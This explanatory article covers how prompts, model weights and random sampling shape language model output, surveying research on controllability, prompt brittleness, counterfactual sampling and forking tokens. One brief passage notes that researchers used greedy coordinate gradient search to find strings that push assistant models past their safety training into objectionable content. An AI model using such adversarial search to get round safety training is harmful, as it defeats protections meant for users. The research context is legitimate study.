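# How far a user's prompt controls what a language model writes

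## How a prompt becomes a response

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a stretch of writing and computes how likely each possible next piece is, and a random draw then picks one. To produce a long answer, the program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. The prompt is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue or answer. A prompt often works as an instruction, which is how users tend to think of it, but it is only one of several things that determine the response, and users cannot see most of the others.

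### Tokens and context

Before the model processes a prompt, a small program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number, and the model works with these numbers. Developers set the list of tokens in advance, and it usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. Until recently, models would confidently miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters.

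The prompt's tokens then join whatever else the model reads to form the context. In a chat service, the context can include earlier messages, files, search results, instructions the company has added that the user doesn't see, and the part of the reply written so far. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current public model, has room for a million tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A one-line question may be a tiny part of the context.

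### One draw after another

Suppose a user types the opening of a story, "The old woman opened the door and found a". The model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would fit next, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Real probabilities are spread over thousands of tokens, but this example assumes only three matter, with probabilities of 0.60 for "letter", 0.30 for "man" and 0.10 for "fox".

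The program then has to pick a token, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a simple way to do it. The program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that "letter" covers the stretch up to 0.60, "man" the stretch from there to 0.90, and "fox" the rest. It then generates a random number and picks the token whose stretch the number lands in. A draw of 0.42 gives "letter", and a draw of 0.93 gives "fox".

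If the number drawn is 0.93, the program adds "fox" to the context, and the model runs again on text that now ends "found a fox". The reply continues from there even though "letter" was six times as likely, and nothing in the text records that "fox" was an unlikely choice. The model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the program draws again. This repeats until the program draws a token that means "stop" or the reply reaches a length limit.

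In symbols, the probability of a whole reply is

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text in the context when the reply begins, y is the complete reply, and yₜ is the token at position t. The upright bar means "given", and the sign ∏ means that the terms for every position in the reply are multiplied together. Each term is a next-token probability like the ones in the story, computed from x and the reply's earlier tokens, y₁ to yₜ₋₁. This is the chain rule of probability, which *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) also applies to text. If "asleep" has a probability of 0.25 after "fox", then "fox asleep" has a probability of 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025.

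Products like this shrink quickly. If each token in a twenty-token reply had a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the chance of getting exactly that reply would be only about 12%. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens. That number overstates the range of meaningfully different replies, since nearly all of the sequences are gibberish and many of the rest say the same thing in different words. Someone who wants a story about a fox won't mind whether the fox is "asleep" or "sleeping". Still, a prompt rarely singles out one reply. It changes how likely each reply is, and random draws determine which one the model writes.

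### Temperature

One setting changes how adventurous the draws are. The temperature, T, enters when the program turns scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula zᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum underneath runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower T stretches the gaps between scores and a higher T squeezes them. For the story about the door, that gives:

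| Temperature | "letter" | "man" | "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

(The bottom row doesn't add up to 1 because of rounding.) The prompt and the model are the same in every row, but the fox goes from about one run in 46 to nearly one in five. As T approaches 0, the program picks the most likely token every time and the random draw has no effect, but Barolo warns that always taking the top token produces boring, repetitive text. Some services also trim the list before drawing. If the program keeps only the two most likely tokens, the fox can't appear whatever the random number, and the probabilities of "letter" and "man" rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

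On several recent models, even developers can't change the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer accepts the setting. *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, specifies 1 as the only allowed value for that model, which was released in June 2026. Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out of their requests to Fable 5.2. Developers can instead set "effort", which governs how much reasoning the model generates on the way to an answer. The model generates this reasoning in the same token-by-token loop, whether or not the user can see it. With these models, there may be many generated tokens between the prompt and the first word of the answer, and the answer depends on all of them.

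### Base models and assistant models

The story about the door treats the model as something that continues a text, which is all a base model does. Developers train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. Given a question, it continues a document in which that question appears, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with four more questions, as on a worksheet. Barolo ran one prompt through two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral. The base version continued the instruction as text, and only the version with further training answered it.

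Base models can be very good at extending text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuing an office story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Continuing the story sensibly requires some understanding of what each character wants and who knows about it.

An assistant model starts out as a base model. Developers then train it further on exchanges between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a context into probabilities, to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. The trained model still continues a document, which is now a dialogue in which the user's message fills the user's turn and the model continues the assistant's turn. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers,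 concludes that the user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

Marks and colleagues think that the further training mostly refines a character that the base model could already produce. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. The researchers extracted a direction associated with the assistant character from the internal activity of the assistant versions of two open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They then shifted the activity of the matching base models along that direction. Given an opening such as "My job is to", the base models now tended to continue in the voice of some helpful kind of human. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether something besides the character also drives the model's output. This makes little difference to the user, because someone else has largely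 chosen the character that answers.

A base model continues the text that the user has begun, whereas with an assistant model the user writes a request and the model generates a separate reply in another voice. With some earlier models, developers could also write the first few words of the reply and let the model continue from there, but Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that try this.

### What fixes an output

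The user's own text, the other text in the context, the trained weights and the random draws together determine what a user gets. Hydari and Iqbal specify that the output is the same every time if all four stay constant, along with the numerical details of the computation and settings such as temperature. The random numbers come from a deterministic procedure, so two copies of a model that start it from the same point will draw the same tokens.

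The user writes the prompt and can add to the rest of the context by uploading a file or continuing the conversation. Users can choose a model from a menu, but have no other control over its weights. They also can't control the random draws that select each token, though they can ask again to get new ones.

How much the prompt, the model and chance each matter depends a lot on what one measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran ten prompts 100 times each on twelve models, always asking for uses for a plastic bottle. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of the ideas, the model for 41%, and differences between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model for 11%. The remaining 12% came from particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number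 of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% of the variation, the model for 51%, and differences between repeated runs for 34%.

The prompts were not designed to change how many ideas came back, so the 4% figure does not show that a user who asked for twenty would fail to get twenty. "Model" here also covers each company's default settings and hidden instructions, as well as the weights. The percentages come from one task with one household object, and it would be a mistake to apply them to legal letters or computer code.

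### Influence, control and the feeling of control

Haase and colleagues measured influence. A prompt has influence if a different prompt would have made different outputs likely. A user has control to the extent that they can reliably get the output they want, so a prompt can have a lot of influence while giving the user little control. One of the ten prompts began by telling the model it was "the most creative person on the planet". It raised originality overall, but by amounts that varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 ranked first of the twelve models on that prompt and as low as eleventh on others, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B hardly improved. A user who tries this prompt on an unfamiliar model will probably change the output, but won't know in advance by how much.

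Users can control a response without foreseeing every word, because they seldom aim for exact words. Whether the element of chance rules out control in principle is a question for philosophers, but in practice one can ask how often users get what they aimed for.

The feeling of control is the user's sense of having brought the result about. It differs from influence and control themselves, and may or may not match how much of either the user had.

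Suppose Anna wants a verse for her father's seventieth birthday card. She tells an assistant model that he keeps bees and that the verse should be dry, with no sentiment. The verse she gets mentions bees. If she had written "trains", it would have mentioned trains, so her prompt clearly influenced the verse. But she has little control over the tone. Suppose that if she sent the same prompt ten times, seven of the verses would end on something about love and golden years, because birthday verses usually do and the model's weights favour it. She sends the prompt once and happens to get one of the three dry verses. It is just what she wanted, and she feels she is good at prompting. If she had got one of the other seven, she would have decided that her prompt needed work.

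Her brother pastes the finished verse back in and asks the model to correct the spelling. He feels that he did nothing, though he would get the result he wants almost every time, which is about as much control as anyone has over a language model.

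## What a prompt can make a model say

Anna's model could write the dry verse she wanted, because it did so in three runs out of ten. She lacked a prompt that would produce it reliably, and she couldn't tell whether one existed. Engineers face a similar problem with aircraft and power stations. They use a branch of mathematics called control theory to work out which states a system can be brought into by acting on it from outside. Since 2023, several research groups have applied control theory to language models, treating the prompt as the outside action. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. It also covers two other ways of steering a model, editing its weights and altering its internal activity while it runs, neither of which is available to users of a chat service.

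### Reachability, controllability and calibration

Call the text already in the context x₀ and the prompt that the user adds u. An output y is reachable from x₀ if at least one available prompt would make the model produce it. The reachable set contains all such outputs:

R(x₀) = { y : some u in U makes the model produce y from x₀ }

U is the set of prompts the user may choose from, such as all prompts of up to ten tokens. The definition requires only that a suitable prompt exists in U, even if nobody has thought of it.

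Controllability is more demanding. As Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use the term, a model is controllable over a set of outputs Y′ if every output in that set is reachable from every starting text:

Y′ ⊆ R(x₀) for every x₀

The outputs can be exact texts or values of some property, such as the number of words in a sentence. If a user can get a seven-word sentence after opening with "Hello" but not after opening with "Hey", the model isn't controllable over any range of lengths that includes seven.

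A model is well calibrated if the gap |r − y| between the requested value r and the delivered value y is small. A shower tap that can produce every temperature but has the wrong markings is controllable but badly calibrated, because the water does not come out at the temperature the user selects.

Controllability is a property of the model and the permitted prompts. It doesn't guarantee that users can reliably get the result they want, because they also have to pick the right prompt.

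Random sampling makes it harder to define what a prompt can make a model say, because it gives almost any text some chance of appearing. Researchers either set a minimum probability for an output to count as reachable or turn random sampling off.

### The first results

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal definition of controllability for language models. Users had recently prompted a popular chatbot into giving disturbing replies, and the researchers wanted to know whether an adversary could make such a bot say anything. Since nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, they considered only "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that a person could have written and posted on the internet. They treated sentences with the same meaning as a single target.

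They concluded that a well-trained model can reach any meaning "albeit with small probability". But their definition of controllability requires some input to lead to the target with a probability close to 1. They argued that chatbots satisfy this too, but the argument relies on a postulate that every meaningful sentence has at least one input that leads to it. They call checking this by exhaustive search trivial in theory and impossible in practice. A later paper, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), judges that the proof needs strong assumptions and that the probabilities may be negligible in practice.

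Later in 2023, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues reported experiments on real models in *What's the Magic Word?*. They used three base models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, and always took the most likely next token instead of sampling at random. They started with 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, each 8 to 32 tokens long. For each fragment, a program searched for a short prompt that, when placed before it, would make the model choose the token that came next in the original text. With prompts of up to ten tokens, the program succeeded at least 97% of the time on every model.

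The researchers express such results with two numbers, k and ε. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of targets if

Pr{ y ∉ Rₖ(x₀) } ≤ ε

where Rₖ(x₀) is the reachable set for prompts of at most k tokens. Here k is 10 and ε is about 0.03.

The true next word is often already likely under the model, so they also tried harder targets. For 25 fragments, they took the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model, and the program reached at least 85% of them. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least likely, it reached only 46% on Falcon-7b. But among the targets it did reach, a token's original rank had little effect on how long the prompt had to be. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely.

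The 54% that the program missed may still be reachable, since a failed search doesn't show that no prompt exists. To show that something is out of reach takes a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues supply one for self-attention, the step in which a model passes information between tokens. A target is unreachable for one self-attention layer if

‖Y⊥‖ > kγ

Here Y⊥ is the part of the layer's output that comes from the fixed text alone and points away from the target. On the right, k is the number of prompt tokens and γ depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text. If the inequality holds, a prompt of k tokens is too short to cancel Y⊥. The limit rises in proportion to k, so a longer prompt can cancel a larger Y⊥. The proof doesn't cover a full model, which has many such layers with other steps in between.

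### Why a person may never find the prompt

For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient. This method starts with a string of tokens and uses the model's weights to calculate which swaps are likely to raise the probability of the target output. It tests those swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. Users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have the weights, so they can't run this search. They can't try every prompt either, because a vocabulary the size of Falcon's, 65,536 tokens, allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts.

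The winning prompt also doesn't have to make sense, because the program scores a candidate only by its effect on the target. The score doesn't favour an English phrase over a string of unrelated fragments. Someone who saw the prompt might not know why it worked or how to adapt it to another case.

The targets were also single tokens, and the researchers left longer outputs to future work. Anna wants a whole verse, and a string that forces the first word to be "Bees" may not control the second word, let alone the tone of the last line.

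Asking a model for help with wording a prompt may not work. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but can't predict which will work best.

Such prompts matter more when someone has the time, skill and motive to look for them. Other researchers have used greedy coordinate gradient to find strings that make assistant models produce objectionable content despite their safety training.

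### Control in a dialogue

Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied requests in plain language, followed by feedback if the result was wrong. They describe a conversation as a control process:

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

The conversation starts with a text x₀. At each turn the user adds an input u, and the model, φ, generates a reply x from the conversation so far. A measuring program, h, turns the reply into a value y, such as its length or formality. The method needs no information about the model's inner workings.

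Since nobody can calculate the reachable set of a large model directly, the researchers estimate it by sampling. They divide the range of y into N bins, run the conversation many times with randomly chosen requests, and record which bins the outputs land in. They disregard any bin with a probability below a threshold p. If a bin has a probability of at least p, the chance that m runs all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen error rate δ, one needs

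m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, that comes to 104 runs. In a check on one model, about 40 runs would have been enough, so the formula is cautious.

The test for controllability repeats this from many starting texts and keeps only the bins that turn up every time. The statistical guarantee is slightly looser than the strict definition, because it covers outputs reachable from at least 90% of starting texts. Even so, a single test takes thousands of conversations.

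The main language experiment was about formality and used three small assistant models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with three to four billion weights each. A fourth model wrote conversation openings unrelated to the task. A program then sent a request for a story at a randomly chosen level of formality, and a trained classifier scored the result from 0 to 1. If the score was off, the program sent a message that the story was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and produced levels. This continued for up to five turns. In half of the tests, the first request included five examples, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100%.

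Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to write formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't. Qwen was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. For Qwen and Gemma, five examples and a single turn covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without examples, while the reverse was true for SmolLM.

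Sample conversations suggest the examples helped because Qwen mostly took the nearest one and changed a few words. The 25% example was "Wow I'm so tired", and when the program asked for 25.65%, Qwen wrote a line about being tired of this weather. That scored 12%, and the next attempt, about being fed up with the rain, scored 25%. This works well, but it depends on already having a text of about the right formality.

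The feedback worked less well than expected, even though it included both the target and the score. Scores often jumped past the target. In one conversation the program asked for 96.31% and Qwen's first attempt scored 99.72%. Over four corrections the model went from "at once" to "immediately" to "without delay" and back to "at once", with no score below 99.6%. The miss was within the study's tolerance of ten points, but the corrections didn't bring the score much closer to the target.

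Cheng and colleagues then tried Qwen models of increasing size without examples. Controllability and calibration both improved with size, and calibration improved most among the smallest models. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Random output would miss by a third, the average distance between two numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A program that always wrote text with a formality of 0.5 would also miss by 0.25. Unlike that program's output, the model's did tend to follow the request, but only loosely.

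Asking for a percentage of formality is unusual, and a model has little reason to have learned this classifier's scale. Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand that some input could produce formality levels of both 0 and 1. The failures therefore apply to one form of request, and they state that their guarantees don't carry over to other inputs, measures or openings.

Results on the other tasks were just as uneven. With examples, Qwen3-4B made no errors when asked for an odd or even number. When asked for sentences with a particular average word length, it covered only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B, and often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat."

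Image generators provided the clearest case of reachability without calibration. Each of the program's requests specified a colour saturation. Two of the generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level across the full set of requests, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a particular level hardly helped.

### Larger models

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested larger language models on a more familiar task, rewriting a text as requested. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The user's goal is a point z\* in a four-dimensional space, the rewritten text is another point ẑ, and the error is the distance between them, ‖z\* − ẑ‖. Each request was for changes to three of the four properties, in ordinary terms such as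 "slightly more formal".

The median error was 0.452 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen scores. These errors combine four properties, so they aren't comparable with the 0.25 for formality alone. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, but they still made changes nobody had asked for. When asked to make a text harder to read, for instance, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. It did worse when a request went against this tendency, with a median error of 0.535 for requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions and 0.404 for requests to move them together.

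Chang and colleagues tried several ways of rewording the prompt on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, including more detailed instructions and an explicit request to leave everything else alone. Some versions improved the amount of change, but the unwanted changes remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best worked better. With four attempts, the 8B model's median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's on a single attempt. The existing prompt could therefore produce better rewrites, but rarely did. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031, so further gains soon required many more attempts. The method also needed a program with access to the exact target to pick the closest rewrite.

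GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the study is a better guide to the kind of error to look for than to the size of that error in a model like Claude Fable 5.2.

### Typos, formatting and phrasing

In all of these experiments someone was trying to steer the model, but prompts also have effects that nobody intends. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard test questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. They added typos, split or merged words, put extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, inserted irrelevant personas, and had a model paraphrase the question. Human experts and a model checked a sample of the altered questions and found that 99.8% had kept all the crucial information.

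Stray characters around the prompt caused the largest drop in average performance, about 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. Commercial models also did worse: changing individual words lowered accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude but 5.7 for GPT-5. These figures are for the most damaging alteration of each kind, so a typical typo does less harm. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typos alone lowered Claude's score by about 2%.

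Alterations can also compound. Pairs of them cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the result depended on their order. Letting Claude reason step by step raised its overall accuracy but only slightly reduced the loss from altered wording, from 2.79 points to 2.38. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Earlier studies had found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affects accuracy.

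Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Wording accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open models and over 25% in the commercial ones. They ran each wording only once, so these shares are upper limits for models that sample their answers randomly.

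Wording can account for half of the variation in a model's results even when it affects few questions. Suppose a model gets ten questions out of 100 right under half of the wordings, and always gets the other 90 right. Wording then accounts for 53% of the variation, although the results on those 90 questions never change. A model that is nearly always right has little variation in total, so a few unstable questions can make up most of it.

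Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. Some scoring programs look for an exact string, and others compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options without checking what it would write. A model that gives the right answer in unexpected words can then be marked wrong. The team ran seven models on six tests, with twelve differently worded templates for each. On one set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

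This is good evidence against the largest claims about phrasing, but much of what *Brittlebench* found is unaffected. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions, while the most consistent losses in *Brittlebench* came from damage to the words themselves. Some of the losses in *Brittlebench* may also be scoring problems, since the multiple-choice tests asked for a single letter, but it is hard to say how many.

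A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each test, with random sampling turned off. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. The figure was 52% for Gemma 2 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On the other 48%, Gemma 2 was right under at least one template and wrong under another, so someone who asked only once would not have known that the wording mattered.

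## What the random draws contribute

When Hua and colleagues turned off random sampling, Gemma 2's answers still changed with the prompt's wording. Chat services usually leave sampling on, so an answer can also change when the wording stays the same. A user who edits a prompt, sends it again and gets a better reply has changed both the text and the random numbers. Separating their effects requires a way to change the prompt while keeping the random numbers the same.

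### The Gumbel method

One way to draw tokens makes this possible. For each position in the reply, the program draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. It adds each number to the natural logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

yₜ = argmaxᵥ [ ln p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + gₜ(v) ]

Here v ranges over the tokens in the vocabulary, gₜ(v) is the random number for token v at position t, and argmax means "the token with the highest total". The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name. The program generates each one by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing g = −ln(−ln u).

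With these numbers, each token is chosen with exactly its probability p. If e stands for −ln u, a token's total is ln p − ln e, or −ln(e / p), so the token with the smallest e / p has the highest total. Each token's e / p behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at random moments, p times an hour on average. The chance that a particular bus comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is p because the probabilities add up to 1.

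In the story about the old woman at the door, the probabilities were 0.6 for "letter", 0.3 for "man" and 0.1 for "fox". Suppose the random numbers are −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The user then puts "The post had just come." in front of the prompt, which changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| | "letter" | "man" | "fox" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, first numbers | −0.51 − 0.2 = −0.71 | −1.20 + 0.9 = −0.30 | −2.30 + 0.1 = −2.20 | "man" |
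| Longer prompt, same numbers | −0.22 − 0.2 = −0.42 | −1.90 + 0.9 = −1.00 | −3.00 + 0.1 = −2.90 | "letter" |
| Short prompt, new numbers (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 | −1.20 − 0.1 = −1.30 | −2.30 + 0.2 = −2.10 | "letter" |

The user could have got from "man" to "letter" by changing the prompt or just by asking again.

The context, the weights and the random numbers together determine the text, so a researcher can hold any two constant and change the third. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this.

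### Would it have written that anyway?

Suppose the user with the longer prompt gets "letter" and wonders whether the added sentence made the difference. Sending the short prompt again gives "letter" 60% of the time, but it draws new random numbers, so the result shows only what the short prompt tends to produce. To learn whether the added sentence changed this particular reply, the user would have to run the short prompt with the same random numbers as the original reply. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, the first test is an intervention and the second is a counterfactual.

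In this example, out of 100 sets of random numbers, about 80 give "letter" with the longer prompt, and 60 of those would have given it with the short prompt too. A user who sees "letter" and credits the added sentence will therefore be wrong three times out of four. The sentence makes "letter" more likely, but it changes the word in only 20 runs out of 100.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that can answer such questions for whole replies. It saves the state of the random number generator at every position, so it can replay the same numbers after an edit. Restarting the generator from the same seed isn't enough, because if the model resumes partway through a reply, the numbers drawn for the first token would be used for a later one.

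Researchers asked Llama 3 8B for a fantasy story about a captain and got one about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and ends up with nothing. They then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words, but with the same numbers as before, it matched almost word for word until the captain sighted the island. Maeve then wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Because both versions used the same random numbers, the name change alone had turned a sad ending into a happy one.

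That is a single story, but the researchers also edited one token in each of 4,000 replies from Llama and a Mistral model of the same size. Reusing the random numbers kept the rest of each reply closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

The method can also reveal influence that a comparison of averages would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent census records for 114 people, and the men and women had the same median income. When the researchers switched a person's sex and reused the same random draws, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

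A finished text doesn't reveal which random numbers produced it, but Ravfogel and colleagues can draw a set that could have produced it. Each token must have had the highest total at its position, so they sample only from random numbers that would have led to that result. They used this method to study changes to a model's weights. Given the opening "Conchiolins (sometimes referred to as", the base version of Llama 3 8B continued with "peyote". With matching random numbers, the assistant version wrote about proteins in eggshells, which is closer to the truth.

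Another test used a version of GPT2-XL, an older model, whose weights had been edited with an existing technique to place the Louvre in Rome. When 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris were replayed, about 55% mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Unrelated details also changed. One sentence that had dated the museum to 1308 now dated it to 1108 and credited a pope. Each different token alters the text that the model continues, so small differences add up quickly.

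These answers depend on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose it instead lays the probabilities along a line from 0 to 1, and the number 0.93 gives "fox". With the longer prompt, "letter" covers the line up to 0.80 and "man" covers 0.80 to 0.95, so 0.93 now gives "man". This is odd, because the added sentence halved the probabilities of both "man" and "fox". The Gumbel method rules out such switches because it replaces a token only with one that has become more likely relative to it. But any given token comes up equally often under both methods, so no number of ordinary runs could show which counterfactual is right. Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel method but acknowledge that its suitability depends on the application.

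*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out another bias in replaying the numbers, which always raises the probability of the token that came up the first time. In the story, a fresh draw from the longer prompt gives "fox" 5% of the time. If the short prompt has already given "fox", replaying its numbers with the longer prompt gives "fox" again 50% of the time. This boost seems reasonable for a word just after a small edit. But each number is tied to a position, so if the new reply has an extra word before that point, the boost for "fox" falls where the sentence may need a verb. The claim that the model "would have written that anyway" is therefore fairly precise for the next word but much less so for the last paragraph.

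Users could also replay the random draws on purpose. Chatzi and colleagues suggest this for someone who likes most of a reply and wants to change a few words without losing the rest. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered random numbers to control how close a new text stays to an existing one.

### How a draw becomes context

Since every drawn token joins the context, the model's own text takes up a growing share of it. With a prompt of 50 tokens, the share after t tokens of reply is

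t / (50 + t)

As a model writes, each token it samples joins the text from which it predicts the next one. If the prompt is 50 tokens long, sampled tokens make up half of that text after 50 tokens of reply, 90% after 450, and about 98% after 2,000, which is perhaps three pages. Hidden instructions or an uploaded file would lower these figures.

A prompt that makes up 2% of the tokens can have more than 2% of the influence, because self-attention, the step that passes information between tokens, gives some tokens far more weight than others. In a small worked example from Hydari and Iqbal, with the three-token context "refund order please", the last position puts 44% of its weight on "order" and 25% on "please". Much of what the model has already written also follows from the prompt. If Anna had asked for a long essay about bees instead of a verse, a model that wrote 2,000 tokens about bees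 would be doing what she asked.

The growing share matters more for tokens that came up by chance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model with a person telling a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel". A person who accidentally says "hole" instead is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might well carry on with a story about a hole. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas a model may settle what happens as it draws each token. They allow that a model with hidden reasoning could be different.

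### Tokens that decide an answer

Unlikely tokens are common in ordinary replies. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool for reading generated text alongside its token probabilities, and tries it on two replies to a question about an essay by Italo Calvino, one from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and one from GPT-4o. The 26th token of the Gemini reply had a probability of only 11.76%, and across both replies 174 tokens had a probability below 70%. Many such draws affect only the phrasing, and the probabilities alone don't show which ones affect more than that.

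To find forking tokens, the points where the likely final answer changes abruptly, Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 thirty questions from each of seven tasks. The model first wrote an answer using the most likely token at every step. At each position, the researchers then took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each one. A second model picked out the final answers, which the researchers used to estimate how likely each one was at every position. Analysing a single answer took about a million tokens.

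One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who shares the birthday but was born in 1967. From there, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. The model's confidence rose from about 40% at the start to nearly 100% at the end, so measuring it only at the end would hide the early uncertainty.

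In a physics question, the model set up a calculation that comes to 8.9, the correct answer. When it came to write the result, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The most likely token led to the wrong answer, 9.8. In a maths problem, the deciding token was a punctuation mark. The most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely one at the start.

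The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero for keeping track of coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. It was 43% for MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and 27% and 30% for two sets of maths problems. For short stories that had to finish with one of two given endings, it was 7%.

That low figure covers only the path the model took. The researchers also estimated the probability that a run finishes without drawing a token that would greatly change the odds of the possible outcomes. This averaged 27% for the stories and 13% for MMLU. Each such token may be unlikely, but the model has many chances to draw one in a reply.

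Part of the jumpiness in these estimates came from the small number of continuations. If a model gives an answer half the time, 30 continuations can easily put the estimate at 40% or 60%. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 continuations for each alternative token, and with 1,000 for two of the questions. The error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected if sampling noise caused it. Most of the apparent jumps disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp forks.

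So forking tokens exist, but they are a minority. Both studies mainly cover short answers from models much weaker than today's, and the later one used two models with only 8 billion weights each. Neither shows how often a single draw changes the direction of a long essay.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same reply

On a shared server, the same prompt often gives different replies even at temperature zero, when the program uses no random numbers.

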